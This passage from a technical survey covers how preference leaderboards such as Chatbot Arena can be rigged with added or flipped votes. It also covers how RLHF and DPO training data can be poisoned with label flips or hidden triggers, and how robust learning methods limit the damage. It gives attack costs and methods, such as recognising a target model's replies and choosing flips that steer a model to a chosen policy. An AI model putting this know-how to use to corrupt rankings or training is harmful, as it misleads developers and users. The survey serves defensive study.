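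*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) compares chosen and random errors more directly, using the same 57,477 votes for both. Flipping 30 chosen votes reversed the order of about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models (less than 1%), while 30 random changes had almost no effect.

The same paper counts how many changes it takes to replace the leader. The searches stopped after changing 5% of the dataset, and when adding comparisons, the computer could choose both the pair and the winner.

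| Dataset | Comparisons | Removals | Flips | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,849 | 50 | 25 | None found |
| MT-Bench (80 prepared questions) | 3,355 | 92 | 46 | None found |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 24 | 15 | 55 |

These are the smallest sets that an approximate search found, so smaller ones may exist. The two groups' counts also differ. For the human votes, Huang and colleagues needed two removals, while Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed five. For WebDev Arena, a leaderboard for web development, they needed 18 and 179 respectively. Different search methods or treatments of ties might explain this, but either way the exact numbers are less reliable than the general finding.

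Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking is harder to change because experts judged the answers to carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench also has only six models, which leaves more room for large gaps between them. The basketball results involve no voters, yet a tiny share of the games still decides who comes first. This suggests that the gap between the top two matters more than the care voters take. Replacing human voters with AI judges also made no consistent difference.

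If two models are nearly tied, their order hardly matters to users. A leaderboard can therefore treat one model as better only when the confidence intervals of their scores don't overlap. Oyarhoseini and colleagues applied this stricter test to pairs of neighbours in each ranking and found that the attacker needed about 13 times as many changes on average. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, the attacker had to flip twelve votes instead of one, which is still only 0.02% of the votes. The paper's intervals are approximate and leave out some sources of error, such as biased judges.

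### Adding votes

An outsider can manipulate a leaderboard by casting new votes, though not by deleting other people's. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulates this on about 1.7 million past votes from Chatbot Arena and estimates that changing a model's rank takes roughly a thousand votes. The fifth-placed model needed 322 extra votes to reach fourth place and 3,127 to reach first. Models near the bottom were easier to move because they usually had fewer votes. The lowest-ranked model in the simulation rose four places with 381 extra votes.

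The simulated attacker could tell with 95% accuracy whether a reply came from the target model, and voted only when one of the two replies seemed to. Because the site picks the pairs, the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast those 3,127 votes. The site can track and limit prompts, so the number of prompts may be a better measure of the attack's difficulty than the number of votes.

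Both figures are far above the nine additions in the table. The dataset was about 30 times larger, and the attacker had to accept whatever pairs the site offered.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can also raise a target model's ranking by voting on pairs that don't include it, because all the scores are linked. They report that hundreds of new votes can improve a ranking, but their main experiments added 20,000, or just over 1% of the total. These votes raised the target models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker only voted for the target in its own pairs.

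Those results are for an attacker who knows the name of every model and has the full voting history. When half of the pairs stayed anonymous, the gain fell to between four and six places. Min and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic simulation with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, where the attacker had to guess which model wrote each reply. The average gain was five places with the full voting history and three with only the public scores.

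Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested several kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models. They added up to 10,000 votes, far more relative to the size of the dataset than in the other simulations. False votes raised models by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 could rise by more than ten. A gain of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes.

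Some of their attacks involved no false answers at all:

- Someone who wants to promote a model can write prompts of a kind it handles well and then vote honestly. Extra votes on Hungarian prompts, for example, moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. Choosing prompts raised models by up to 15 places.
- A company can enter copies of other models. A model's score depends partly on which opponents it and its rivals face, so the copies can help a model they don't resemble. Ten copies raised models by up to 15 places, though most gained between one and seven.

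Entering copies of a model and also choosing the prompts raised one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten. A lie budget doesn't protect against this, because every vote can be true and the ranking can still mislead when the votes no longer come from a normal mix of prompts and opponents.

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulations needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so a gain that took 2,000 votes in the experiment might take around 100,000 there. The site's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, have about as many votes as the experiment's dataset.

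None of these researchers tried to manipulate a live ranking. The 2025 simulation of roughly a thousand votes was run with Chatbot Arena's developers, who said at the time that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. The site already had bot detection, rate limits and checks for suspicious users, and it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA. By the paper's estimate, an attack on a site with no defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it for learning to recognise the target model. Rate limits and logins raise the cost by forcing the attacker to maintain many accounts.

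Filtering the votes is less effective. Min and colleagues discarded every added vote for a model whose chance of winning was below 30% under the existing scores. This simple filter, which resembles the trimming defences for training data, cut the attacker's gain from about ten places to six or seven. The false votes that got through were between more closely matched models, where an honest voter might well have given the same answer. Fleisig and colleagues gave less weight to wins by low-ranked models. This reduced the largest gain from entering copies from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

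### Poisoned training data

In 2023 and 2024, several groups showed experimentally that false preference data can change a trained language model's behavior. They altered labels, planted hidden trigger words or inserted invented comparisons. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how many comparisons an attacker has to add to make the learner adopt a chosen policy. The paper assumes the attacker knows everything about the training process and can write a pair of replies with any desired difference in features.

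Suppose the learner has *T* clean comparisons of single replies and uses RLHF with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let *w* be the weights of a reward function that leads to the attacker's policy, and let λ be a training setting that keeps the learned weights small. Nika and colleagues prove that the attacker never needs more than about

$$\frac{\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2+2T\lVert w\rVert}{0.28}$$

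extra comparisons. With λ = 1, weights of length 1 and 1,000 clean comparisons, that is about 7,200, and with 10,000 clean comparisons it is about 72,000. An attacker who has to outnumber the honest labelers by seven to one isn't much of a threat, but this is only an upper limit. It allows for clean data that pull against the attacker as hard as possible, so a real attack may need far fewer.

For DPO, the paper also proves a minimum number of comparisons that the attacker must add. Without clean data, this minimum grows with the square of the distance between the weights of the starting model and those of the attacker's target. At λ = 1 and a distance of 10, it is about 360 comparisons, ignoring the error that the attacker tolerates. With clean data, the formula subtracts *T*, the number of clean comparisons, so 1,000 clean comparisons give a minimum of −640, which places no limit on the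 attacker. The theorems prove that adding a number of comparisons proportional to the size of the dataset is enough for the attack. They don't prove that the attacker must add that many, although Yang and colleagues describe the result that way.

Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of labels an attacker must flip to make the method learn a chosen set of weights. The flips have to cancel the clean data's gradient at those weights, and each flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β, so the number of flips must be at least the gradient's norm divided by 2β. If new comparisons come from similar labelers, the gradient grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, and so does the minimum number of flips.

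They also tested whether an attacker could find the right flips, using small samples from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In one test they took 50 comparisons, picked seven to flip and worked out which model this would produce. They then gave that model as the target to their two search methods, which both found the same seven comparisons in less than a second. The model trained on the flipped labels was about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the target.

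The experiment shows that someone can work backwards from a desired model to the flips that produce it. It doesn't measure how much harm seven well-chosen flips can do, because Yang and colleagues built the target from flips they had sampled themselves, so it was certain to be reachable. An attacker with a different goal might find that no small set of flips achieves it. The seven flips were also 14% of the 50 labels, which is more than a few errors. A larger test flipped ten of 401 comparisons, about 2.5%, but its target was also certain to be reachable.

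The attacker in these tests knew the features of every reply, and the model was log-linear. In a large neural network, the effect of flipping a label generally changes during training, so an attacker can't add up the effects in advance in the same way. This makes the attack harder to plan but doesn't make the network safe. Neither set of bounds gives the number of false labels needed to corrupt a full-sized chatbot.

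## What can a learner guarantee when some comparisons are corrupted?

Some methods have guarantees that hold no matter which answers are false. Their strength depends partly on whether the learner can still choose its questions.

In online learning, the learner requests one comparison at a time while it is already serving people. For example, a news app might show a reader two summaries and ask which is better. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies an adversary who sees both options and the honest answer, then decides whether to flip it. The adversary can flip at most *k* answers in *T* rounds, and the learner receives only the resulting answers. The learner must be given the features of every option, the limit *k* and the largest possible difference in reward.

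When the dataset is fixed, the labelers finish before training starts. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume that an attacker inspects all the comparisons and then changes at most a fraction ε of them. The learner has to know ε. The attacker may alter the features of the options as well as the labels.

In both settings, honest answers follow the Bradley–Terry model or a similar formula, so they can be wrong by chance. The corrupted answers are in addition to these random errors.

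### Giving less weight to answers about unfamiliar features

Di and colleagues give an answer less weight when the learner knows little about the features in which the two options differ, because a false answer then has more influence. For example, if the learner has asked hundreds of questions about length but none about humour, the other answers would outweigh a false one about length, but a false answer about humour would alone determine the learner's estimate of that preference.

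To measure this, the learner keeps a record of its past questions in a matrix. Let $z_t$ be the features of one option minus those of the other in round *t*. The matrix and the uncertainty of a new question are

$$\Sigma_t=\lambda I+\kappa\sum_{i<t}w_i\,z_iz_i^{\top} \qquad \text{and} \qquad u_t=\sqrt{z_t^{\top}\Sigma_t^{-1}z_t},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of answer *i* and λ is a fixed setting. The constant κ is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at the largest possible difference in reward, where the answers reveal least about the exact size of the difference. Each round then goes as follows:

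1. The learner estimates the reward function from all earlier answers, counting each one according to its weight.
2. It picks the two options with the highest total estimated reward, plus a bonus that grows with the uncertainty $u_t$. The bonus makes it try options that it doesn't know much about.
3. The labeler answers, and the adversary may flip the answer.
4. The learner gives the answer the weight $w_t=\min(1,\,a/u_t)$, where *a* is a threshold chosen in advance.

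With these weights, one flip can shift the estimate by at most *a*, on a scale that adjusts for how much the learner knows in each direction. All *k* flips together can shift it by at most *ak*, whenever they happen. Di and colleagues set $a=\sqrt{d}/(k\sqrt{\kappa})$, which keeps the total shift no larger than the uncertainty from random errors.

This protection slows learning from honest answers. Suppose there are ten features, rewards differ by at most 1, and the adversary can flip 100 answers. With the paper's settings, if two options differ only in a new feature, by 1, the first answer about them gets a weight of only 0.14, where full weight is 1. An answer about that feature gets full weight only after the weights of the earlier ones add up to about 980.

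### The regret bound and why it can't be much better

Di and colleagues measure success by regret, which here adds up over all rounds how far the two options on display fall short of the best one available. They prove that, with high probability,

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt T}{\kappa}+\frac{dk}{\kappa}\right),$$

where the tilde means that the formula ignores logarithmic factors as well as constants. The first term is the cost of learning from honest but noisy answers, and the second is the cost of the flips.

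They also prove that no method can do better in general. An example with ten summaries shows why the second term is unavoidable. One summary is better than the other nine, which are equally good, so honest answers about any two of the nine are coin tosses. The adversary flips just enough answers about the best summary to make its first 100 comparisons look like coin tosses too. After 250 rounds the learner has shown 500 summaries, so at most five of the ten can have appeared 100 or more times. If the best one has appeared fewer than 100 times, the learner still has no information about which it is. With *d* options and *k* flips, the learner can go on the order of *dk* rounds without that information.

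This proof uses a straight-line formula for the answers instead of the Bradley–Terry curve. For the Bradley–Terry curve, Di and colleagues give a refined method that removes 1/κ from the first term once *T* is large. This is a big improvement, because 1/κ is about 5 when rewards differ by at most 1, 57 when they can differ by 4, and 405 when they can differ by 6. The second term still contains 1/κ, because the adversary can save its flips for comparisons where one option is clearly much better.

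If the learner doesn't know *k*, it has to choose a limit in advance. The bound then holds with the limit in place of *k*, but the guarantee is lost if the true number of flips exceeds the limit. A limit of about √*T*, or 100 flips in 10,000 rounds, increases the bound by no more than a constant factor. Di and colleagues cite a 2022 result by He and others showing that the learner can't do much better. If a method has near-optimal regret on honest answers, it can't also keep its average regret shrinking towards zero against this kind of adversary once the number of flips reaches the order of √*T*. In the number game, by contrast, a learner can allow for many lies and still finish quickly if the labeler is honest.

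### From regret to questions

Dividing the bound by *T* gives the average regret per round. With ten features and κ = 0.2, this is

$$\frac{50}{\sqrt T}+\frac{50k}{T},$$

if we drop the constant factors and logarithms. Rewards differ by at most 1 here and each round shows two options, so the average can't exceed 2.

| Comparisons, *T* | No flips | 100 flips in total | 1% of answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
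| 10,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.55 |

A fixed number of flips matters less as the learner asks more questions. To bring the average to 0.1, the learner needs 250,000 comparisons without flips and about 343,000 with 100 flips, or roughly 930 more per flip. If 1% of the answers are flipped, the average in this formula never falls below 0.5.

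These figures are useful for comparing the columns, but not for planning a survey, because they leave out a factor of 4 and several logarithms from the inequality in the paper's proof. With 100 flips and a 5% chance of failure, the full inequality guarantees an average of 0.1 only after about three billion comparisons. At 250,000 comparisons it guarantees nothing, because the bound is above the maximum of 2. The method may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

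Asking more questions can't remove the effect of lies that make up a constant share of the answers. Suppose summary A is 0.04 better than summary B, so that honest labelers pick A 51% of the time. An adversary who flips 1% of the answers can lower this to 50%, and then the learner can't tell which summary is better, however many answers it collects. The adversary can hide larger differences by concentrating the flips. If only a tenth of the comparisons involve A, the adversary can use the same 1% to flip 10% of those and hide a difference of 0.4.

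### When the worst outcomes matter most

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, September 2026) extends uncertainty weighting to a learner that judges a policy by its worst outcomes, since an average over all outcomes can hide rare disasters. The learner uses conditional value-at-risk, which is the average reward in the worst fraction *q* of cases. If *q* is 0.05, for example, it averages only the worst 5%. In each round, the learner tries a policy and the labeler compares what happened with a fixed reference case. As before, the adversary sees the honest answer before deciding whether to flip it, and the learner needs an upper limit on the number of flips.

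The leading terms of the regret bound become

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{T}{q}}+\frac{dk}{\kappa q}\right).$$

At *q* = 0.05, the loss from random errors rises by a factor of 4.5 and the loss from each flip by a factor of 20. Ni and Lai explain that an outcome in the worst 5% can count up to 20 times as much as in an ordinary average, so a mistake about its reward can too.

They tested the method in a small simulation with nine policies, 20 flips in 6,000 rounds and *q* = 0.2. Across four kinds of attack, the average final regret was between 2,603 and 2,700. A version that allowed for flips but gave every answer full weight had about twice as much regret, between 5,367 and 5,505.

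They also included a method that ignored the possibility of flips, and it could have lower regret than either of the others. But its uncertainty estimates were wrong. With 80 flips, only 1.3% of the answers, the true reward function fell outside its confidence region at some point in each of the ten trials, while the weighted method's region always contained it. A learner without the protection may therefore get better results in mild conditions, but its error estimates are unreliable.

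### What a fixed dataset has to contain

With a fixed dataset, the learner can't ask more questions where it is unsure. If only 100 of 10,000 comparisons involve summaries that name their sources, an attacker who can change 1% of the dataset can reverse all 100. Guarantees for fixed datasets therefore assume that the data cover the relevant options well enough.

The strongest assumption is uniform coverage, which requires the compared options to differ enough in every direction of feature space. Few real datasets are likely to satisfy it, since labelers mostly see replies that a language model would plausibly write. A weaker assumption requires the data to cover only what a good policy would do. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one version, the relative condition number, as roughly the worst-case ratio between how often a good policy does something and how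 often it appears in the data. If a good policy names its sources in half of its summaries but only 1% of the summaries in the data do, the ratio is about 50.

Mandal and colleagues first estimate the reward function in a way that tolerates false answers. Under uniform coverage, the learner does this by trimming:

1. It starts with all reward weights at zero.
2. It keeps the share 1 − ε of comparisons that fit the current weights best and ignores the others.
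3. It fits new weights to the comparisons it kept.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the fit hardly improves.

The learner thus ignores the most surprising answers, whether they come from an attacker or from an honest labeler with unusual taste. The steps may stop at a solution that isn't the best, but Mandal and colleagues show that it is good enough for their bound to hold. Because the attacker may also have changed the features, the learner filters out extreme feature values before it starts. After estimating the rewards, it uses another part of the data to find a good policy for them, with a method that also tolerates corruption.

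When coverage is weaker, the data are consistent with a range of reward functions, and the learner looks for the policy that does best under the worst of them. The next table shows how the error depends on ε. It leaves out all other factors, such as the number of features and the quality of the coverage, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| What the data must satisfy | Error grows in proportion to | At ε = 1% | At ε = 0.01% |
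|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | $\varepsilon\, e^{\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}}$ | 0.086 | 0.0021 |
| Bounded relative condition number | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Bounded generalised coverage ratio | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The first formula is nearly proportional to ε when ε is tiny, and researchers usually describe it that way, but at 1% it hardly differs from the square root. In the second row, cutting the attacker's budget by 99% reduces the guaranteed error by only two thirds.

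Mandal and colleagues designed a new method for the third row, which uses a related measure of coverage. Their method also needs far less computation than the one in the second row, which has to solve a policy problem on the order of $d^5/\varepsilon^3$ times. For ten features and ε = 1%, that is about 100 billion times, even if each case involves only a single decision. The number of solutions the newer method needs is proportional to 1/ε.

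*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to several agents, such as self-driving cars that share a road. Each agent has its own reward function, so every comparison has one answer per agent. The learner looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Its error is the total of what each agent could still gain by such a change.

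To check that no car would gain by driving faster, the learner needs to know what happens when one car speeds up. Nika and colleagues therefore assume the data cover the equilibrium and every case in which a single agent departs from it. The error then grows with √ε and in proportion to the number of agents. Under uniform coverage, it again grows almost in proportion to ε, which they describe as the best possible.

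Finding a Nash equilibrium can take an impractical amount of computation, so they also give a faster method for finding a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate their actions. Its error also grows with √ε. More data shrinks another term in the error bounds but not the part that depends on ε, just as the effect of a constant share of lies persists in online learning.

### Correcting for a known rate of random flips

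A simpler approach is to assume that every label flips at random with a known probability *p*. Yang and colleagues describe a correction for DPO that Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024. If $\ell$ is the usual training loss for the recorded answer and $\ell'$ is the loss for the opposite answer, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\ell-p\,\ell'}{1-2p}.$$

With *p* = 0.3, this is 1.75 times the loss for the recorded answer minus 0.75 times the loss for the opposite one. If the flips are random, the extra terms cancel on average and leave the loss for the honest answer.

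For a single repeated question, the correction estimates the honest count from the recorded one. In the earlier example with 1,000 comparisons, 50 random flips reduced the longer summary's 520 votes to about 518. The correction for a 5% flip rate subtracts 50 from 518 and divides the result by 0.9, which gives 520 again.

When an attacker chose the 50 flips, only 470 votes for the longer summary were left. The correction turns this into 467, which is further from the true 520. If the attacker flips 300 of the 520, 220 remain, and a correction for 30% noise estimates that −200 labelers preferred the longer summary. Training then pushes the model towards shorter summaries without limit, unless something else stops it.

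### Treating errors as rare outliers

Bukharin and colleagues give each comparison its own offset instead of assuming a flip rate. The learner adds this offset to the difference in reward before applying the Bradley–Terry formula, so a large offset can explain a surprising answer without changing the rewards. To stop the learner from explaining every answer this way, the method penalizes each offset by λ times its size, so that most stay at zero.

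The offset limits how much any answer can influence training. Without it, an answer with probability *p* under the current rewards influences them with strength 1 − *p*. The offset caps this strength at λ. With λ = 0.5, an answer with a probability of 5% has strength 0.5 instead of 0.95, the same as an answer about two options with equal rewards. The learner can calculate each offset with a simple formula, so training takes hardly any longer.

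Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error of the estimated rewards is at most on the order of (*s* + *M*)/*T*, where *s* is the number of corrupted comparisons and *M* is the number of separate rewards to estimate. With 1,000 rewards, up to 1,000 corrupted comparisons at most double this bound. As in the other settings, if a constant share of the comparisons is corrupted, the bound stops shrinking as the dataset grows.

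With the theorem's value of λ taken as written, the best offset for every comparison is zero. The method is then the same as ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting, so the theorem doesn't show that offsets help.

The simulated robots give better evidence. The method did better than standard training in 26 of the 27 combinations of robot, kind of error and severity, although some differences were small. At the harshest setting of chance errors, the Hopper robot trained with the method reached 0.65 of the reward it gets when trained on the true reward function, compared with 0.36 for standard training. When the errors reversed the clearest pairs, the method raised this fraction from 0.08 to 0.16. The robot still failed, even though a cap on surprising answers should limit this kind of error most.

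### Removing the pairs that could do the most damage

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed Trim-K, a defence for DPO that removes the pairs whose labels would do the most damage if they were false, rather than trying to find the false labels. As before, the learner knows only an upper limit *K* on the number of flipped labels, and the attacker may know the defence.

The method relies on the fixed gradient shift that flipping a label causes in a log-linear model. The length of this shift is the same whichever reply the label favours, so the attacker can't hide a pair with a large shift by flipping its label. Before training, the learner calculates this length for every pair, removes the *K* pairs with the largest shifts and trains on the rest.

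Let $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$ be the lengths in descending order. Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient differs from the one that plain DPO would have on clean data by at most

$$\frac{K s_{K+1}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_j}{T}\;+\;\frac{K s_{K+1}}{T-K}.$$

The first term limits the error from throwing away *K* pairs, most of which may have been labeled honestly, and the second limits the effect of flipped labels among the remaining pairs.

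Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons and the attacker can flip 50. The 50 most dangerous pairs have length 2 and the others 0.5. Without a defence, the attacker can shift the gradient by at most 50 × 2/1,000 = 0.1. With Trim-K, the surviving flips can shift it by only 0.026, but the error from the removed data can be as large as 0.125, for a total of about 0.15. The formula's limit for Trim-K is higher than plain DPO's in every case, because its first term already includes plain DPO's limit. Trim-K can still help if the removed pairs have roughly the same average gradient as the others, since removing them then changes little, but the formula doesn't guarantee that similarity.

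A milder version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps all the pairs but gives the most dangerous ones less weight. In the main experiment, the weights rose from 0.09 for the most dangerous pair to nearly 1 for the *K*th most dangerous.

That experiment used 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and flipped 30% of the labels. Yang and colleagues call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. They compared each trained model with the one that plain DPO produces on clean labels, measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' choices among 100 candidate replies. A divergence of 0 means the choices are identical.

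| Method | No attack | Random flips | Flips of the most dangerous pairs | Flips towards a chosen target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Plain DPO with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
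| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

The correction for random flips was the best method against random flips but the worst in this table against both attacks. Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes, but it did worse than no defence against the attack with a chosen target. In that attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, along with many honest ones.

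A penalty for moving away from the starting model helped much more against that attack. Trimming reduced the distance from the clean model a little further, from 0.130 to 0.118. WDPO, a method for data whose mix of labelers or topics may change, had the lowest distance. Its results barely vary between columns, even when there is no attack. In this experiment its loss also penalised distance from the starting model, so it may be robust mainly because it learns less from the labels, true or false. The measure shows only how close each model stays to the clean one, not whether it gives better answers.

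The zeros in the first column are for a learner that knows there is no attack and sets *K* to 0. When the learner wrongly allowed for 48,000 flips on clean data, Trim-K ended at a distance of 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K at 0.007. Both are less than the damage from random flips, so overestimating *K* did fairly little harm here.

A defense can do more harm than good when the attack is small. Yang and colleagues repeated the attack with a chosen target on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets, using a simpler measure with two candidate replies. With 5% of the labels flipped on the Stanford data, the shift was 0.015 for plain DPO and 0.030 for Trim-K with the penalty. With 30% flipped, the shift was 0.110 for plain DPO and 0.039 for Trim-K with the penalty. The other two datasets showed the same pattern.

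The learner also has to choose *K*. With 20% of the labels flipped, Yang and colleagues picked the value that brought each model closest to the clean one on held-out comparisons. The best *K* was 0 (no trimming) in 16 of 18 cases without the penalty, and often 32% with it. These values don't estimate the true number of flips, and a real learner couldn't choose *K* this way because it has no clean model to compare with.

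The guarantees cover only log-linear models, because in a neural network the learner's list of dangerous pairs goes out of date during training. Yang and colleagues tested a very small network with 30% of the labels flipped. Plain DPO ended at a distance of 0.213, DPO with the penalty at 0.141, and Trim-K with the penalty at 0.115. Updating the list every 500 training steps reduced the distance for Trim-K with the penalty to 0.106.

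## How many honest labelers are needed when others are malicious?

A malicious labeler can give the same false answer every time the learner repeats a question, and so can an honest labeler who has made up their mind. Computer scientists call such errors persistent. To check for a persistent error, the learner has to ask someone else.

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) assumes that each labeler, honest or not, always gives the same answer to the same pair. Honest labelers still follow the Bradley–Terry model, but the randomness comes from which labeler is asked. If summary A beats summary B with probability 0.73, about 73 of every 100 honest labelers choose A every time they see the pair.

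### Random panels

Suppose 20% of a large pool of labelers is malicious and the honest ones always answer correctly. The learner puts each question to a randomly chosen panel and takes the majority answer. A panel of five gives a false answer if at least three of its members are malicious and lie, which has a probability of

$$\binom53(0.2)^3(0.8)^2+\binom54(0.2)^4(0.8)+(0.2)^5\approx 0.058.$$

The probability of a malicious majority falls to about 0.4% for a panel of 15, where at least eight members would have to be malicious. The last two columns of the table apply this to 25 questions, which are enough to identify one goal among a million when one answer may be false.

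| Panel size | Malicious majority, 40% of pool malicious | Malicious majority, 20% of pool malicious | Average false panel answers in 25 (20% malicious) | Chance of more than one (20% malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 5 | 97% |
| 5 | 32% | 5.8% | 1.4 | 43% |
| 15 | 21% | 0.4% | 0.1 | 0.5% |

Even when a large share of labelers are malicious, panels give only a small number of false answers, which a lie-tolerant search can handle. With a new panel of 15 for each question, the search takes 375 answers and fails about 0.5% of the time. An ordinary search uses only 20 questions but fails if any panel is wrong, so it needs panels of 27, or 540 answers, to be as reliable.

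For such a short search, the learner could also put all 20 questions to a single panel of 15. That takes 300 answers and fails only if this one panel has a malicious majority, again about 0.4% of the time. The trouble is that nobody can label a whole dataset of 100,000 comparisons. With many questions and a new panel for each, the panels have to grow. Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, note that all *m* majority answers are right with probability 1 − δ if each panel has on the order of

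$$\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{(\alpha-\tfrac12)^2}$$

members, where α is the honest share of the pool. Going from 80% honest labelers to 60% makes the panels nine times as large.

Awasthi and colleagues avoid most of this extra labeling by training a prediction rule while the answers come in. The learner first trains a rough rule on a small sample labeled by large panels. It then asks one labeler at a time about each further question and stops as soon as the majority agrees with the rule. If the rule is right and 70% of labelers are honest, this takes at most 2.5 answers on average. If the majority keeps contradicting the rule, the rule is probably wrong on that question, so the learner saves its large panels for such questions. It trains a second rule that concentrates on the first one's mistakes and a third on questions where the first two disagree. If each rule is wrong on 5% of the questions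 it trained for, a majority vote of the three is wrong on at most 0.7%. No labeler has to answer more than one question.

Labeling panels tend to be small in practice. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) uses one dataset in which five workers judged each social media comment, and another in which two ordinary labelers and two experts answered each of 10,461 comparisons.

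### Who answers which question

The panel calculation assumes that the learner assigns labelers at random. Suppose 1,000 labelers answer three questions each, which fills 200 panels of 15. With random assignment, about one panel has a malicious majority. The 200 malicious labelers have 600 answers in total and need eight to control a panel, so if they can choose their questions, they can control 75 panels. That is more than a third of the panel answers, so even an adaptive search that can ask any yes–no question is not guaranteed to find the target.

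Whoever assigns the questions can have a similar influence even if nobody lies. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) simulated a data collector who uses people's past judgments to decide whom to ask about what. Every person still answers the same number of questions and every item still gets the same number of answers. On one split of a dataset about chatbot safety, a model trained on the steered answers flagged 63 percentage points more replies as unsafe than models trained on assignments that ignored past judgments. On another split, the difference was five points. In a second task, rating hazards in road videos, the collector could move the average score about 3.5 points up or down on a 100-point scale. Setting some of the assignments by a rule that ignores judgments narrowed the gap between the results of steering up and steering down.

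### When honest labelers disagree

The calculation also assumes that honest labelers agree. Suppose only 70% of them prefer the better summary, and the malicious 20% of the pool all pick the other one. The better summary then gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the votes, and a panel of 15 picks the wrong one 32% of the time. Larger panels reduce this error. But if fewer than 62.5% of honest labelers prefer the better summary, it gets less than half of the votes, and larger panels make the wrong answer more likely. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this happens whenever the two rewards differ by less than 0.51. A malicious fifth of the pool can therefore reverse every comparison this close, producing far more false answers than the 0.4% in the table.

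The honest share has to be higher still when honest labelers agree less with each other. If they pick the better option 55% of the time and the others never do, more than 91% of the pool has to be honest for the majority to be right. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) likewise concludes that a majority vote needs almost the entire crowd to be competent when the competent labelers are only slightly better than chance.

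A learner ranking many options can do better than taking a separate vote on each pair, because a labeler's answers about other pairs may reveal that the labeler is malicious.

### How liars distort Rank Centrality

Datar and colleagues start from Rank Centrality, a popular method for turning comparisons into scores. They give each option *i* a positive weight $w_i$, and an honest labeler prefers *i* to *j* with probability $w_i/(w_i+w_j)$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with each weight equal to *e* raised to the option's reward.

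Rank Centrality scores each option by the share of time a token would spend there while moving between options. At each step, a rival to the current option is chosen at random, and the token moves there with a probability equal to the rival's share of wins in that pair. The token therefore moves to good options often and leaves them rarely, which gives them higher scores. If two options have weights 3 and 1, the token has a 25% chance of leaving the better one at each step and a 75% chance of leaving the worse one. In the long run it spends three quarters of its time at the better option, which matches the 3 to 1 ratio of the weights.

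If 20% of the labelers always vote for the worse option, the better option's share of wins drops from 75% to 60%, and the ratio of their scores drops from 3 to 1.5. Collecting more votes from the same pool only narrows the estimate around 1.5.

Datar and colleagues prove that this also happens with many options. For some sets of weights, the error doesn't shrink towards zero as long as the malicious share stays constant. They measure the error as the distance between the estimated and true scores, divided by the length of the true score vector. With 20% malicious labelers and weights that differ by at most a factor of three, the minimum error they prove is only about 0.0005 for a long list of options, so the evidence for serious damage comes from the experiments.

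### Filtering labelers with Byzantine Spectral Ranking

The adversary in this model controls all the malicious labelers. It knows the true weights, which pairs the learner asks about, the algorithm, and the honest labelers' questions and votes. The learner has to decide in advance which labeler answers which question, so this is a batch method.

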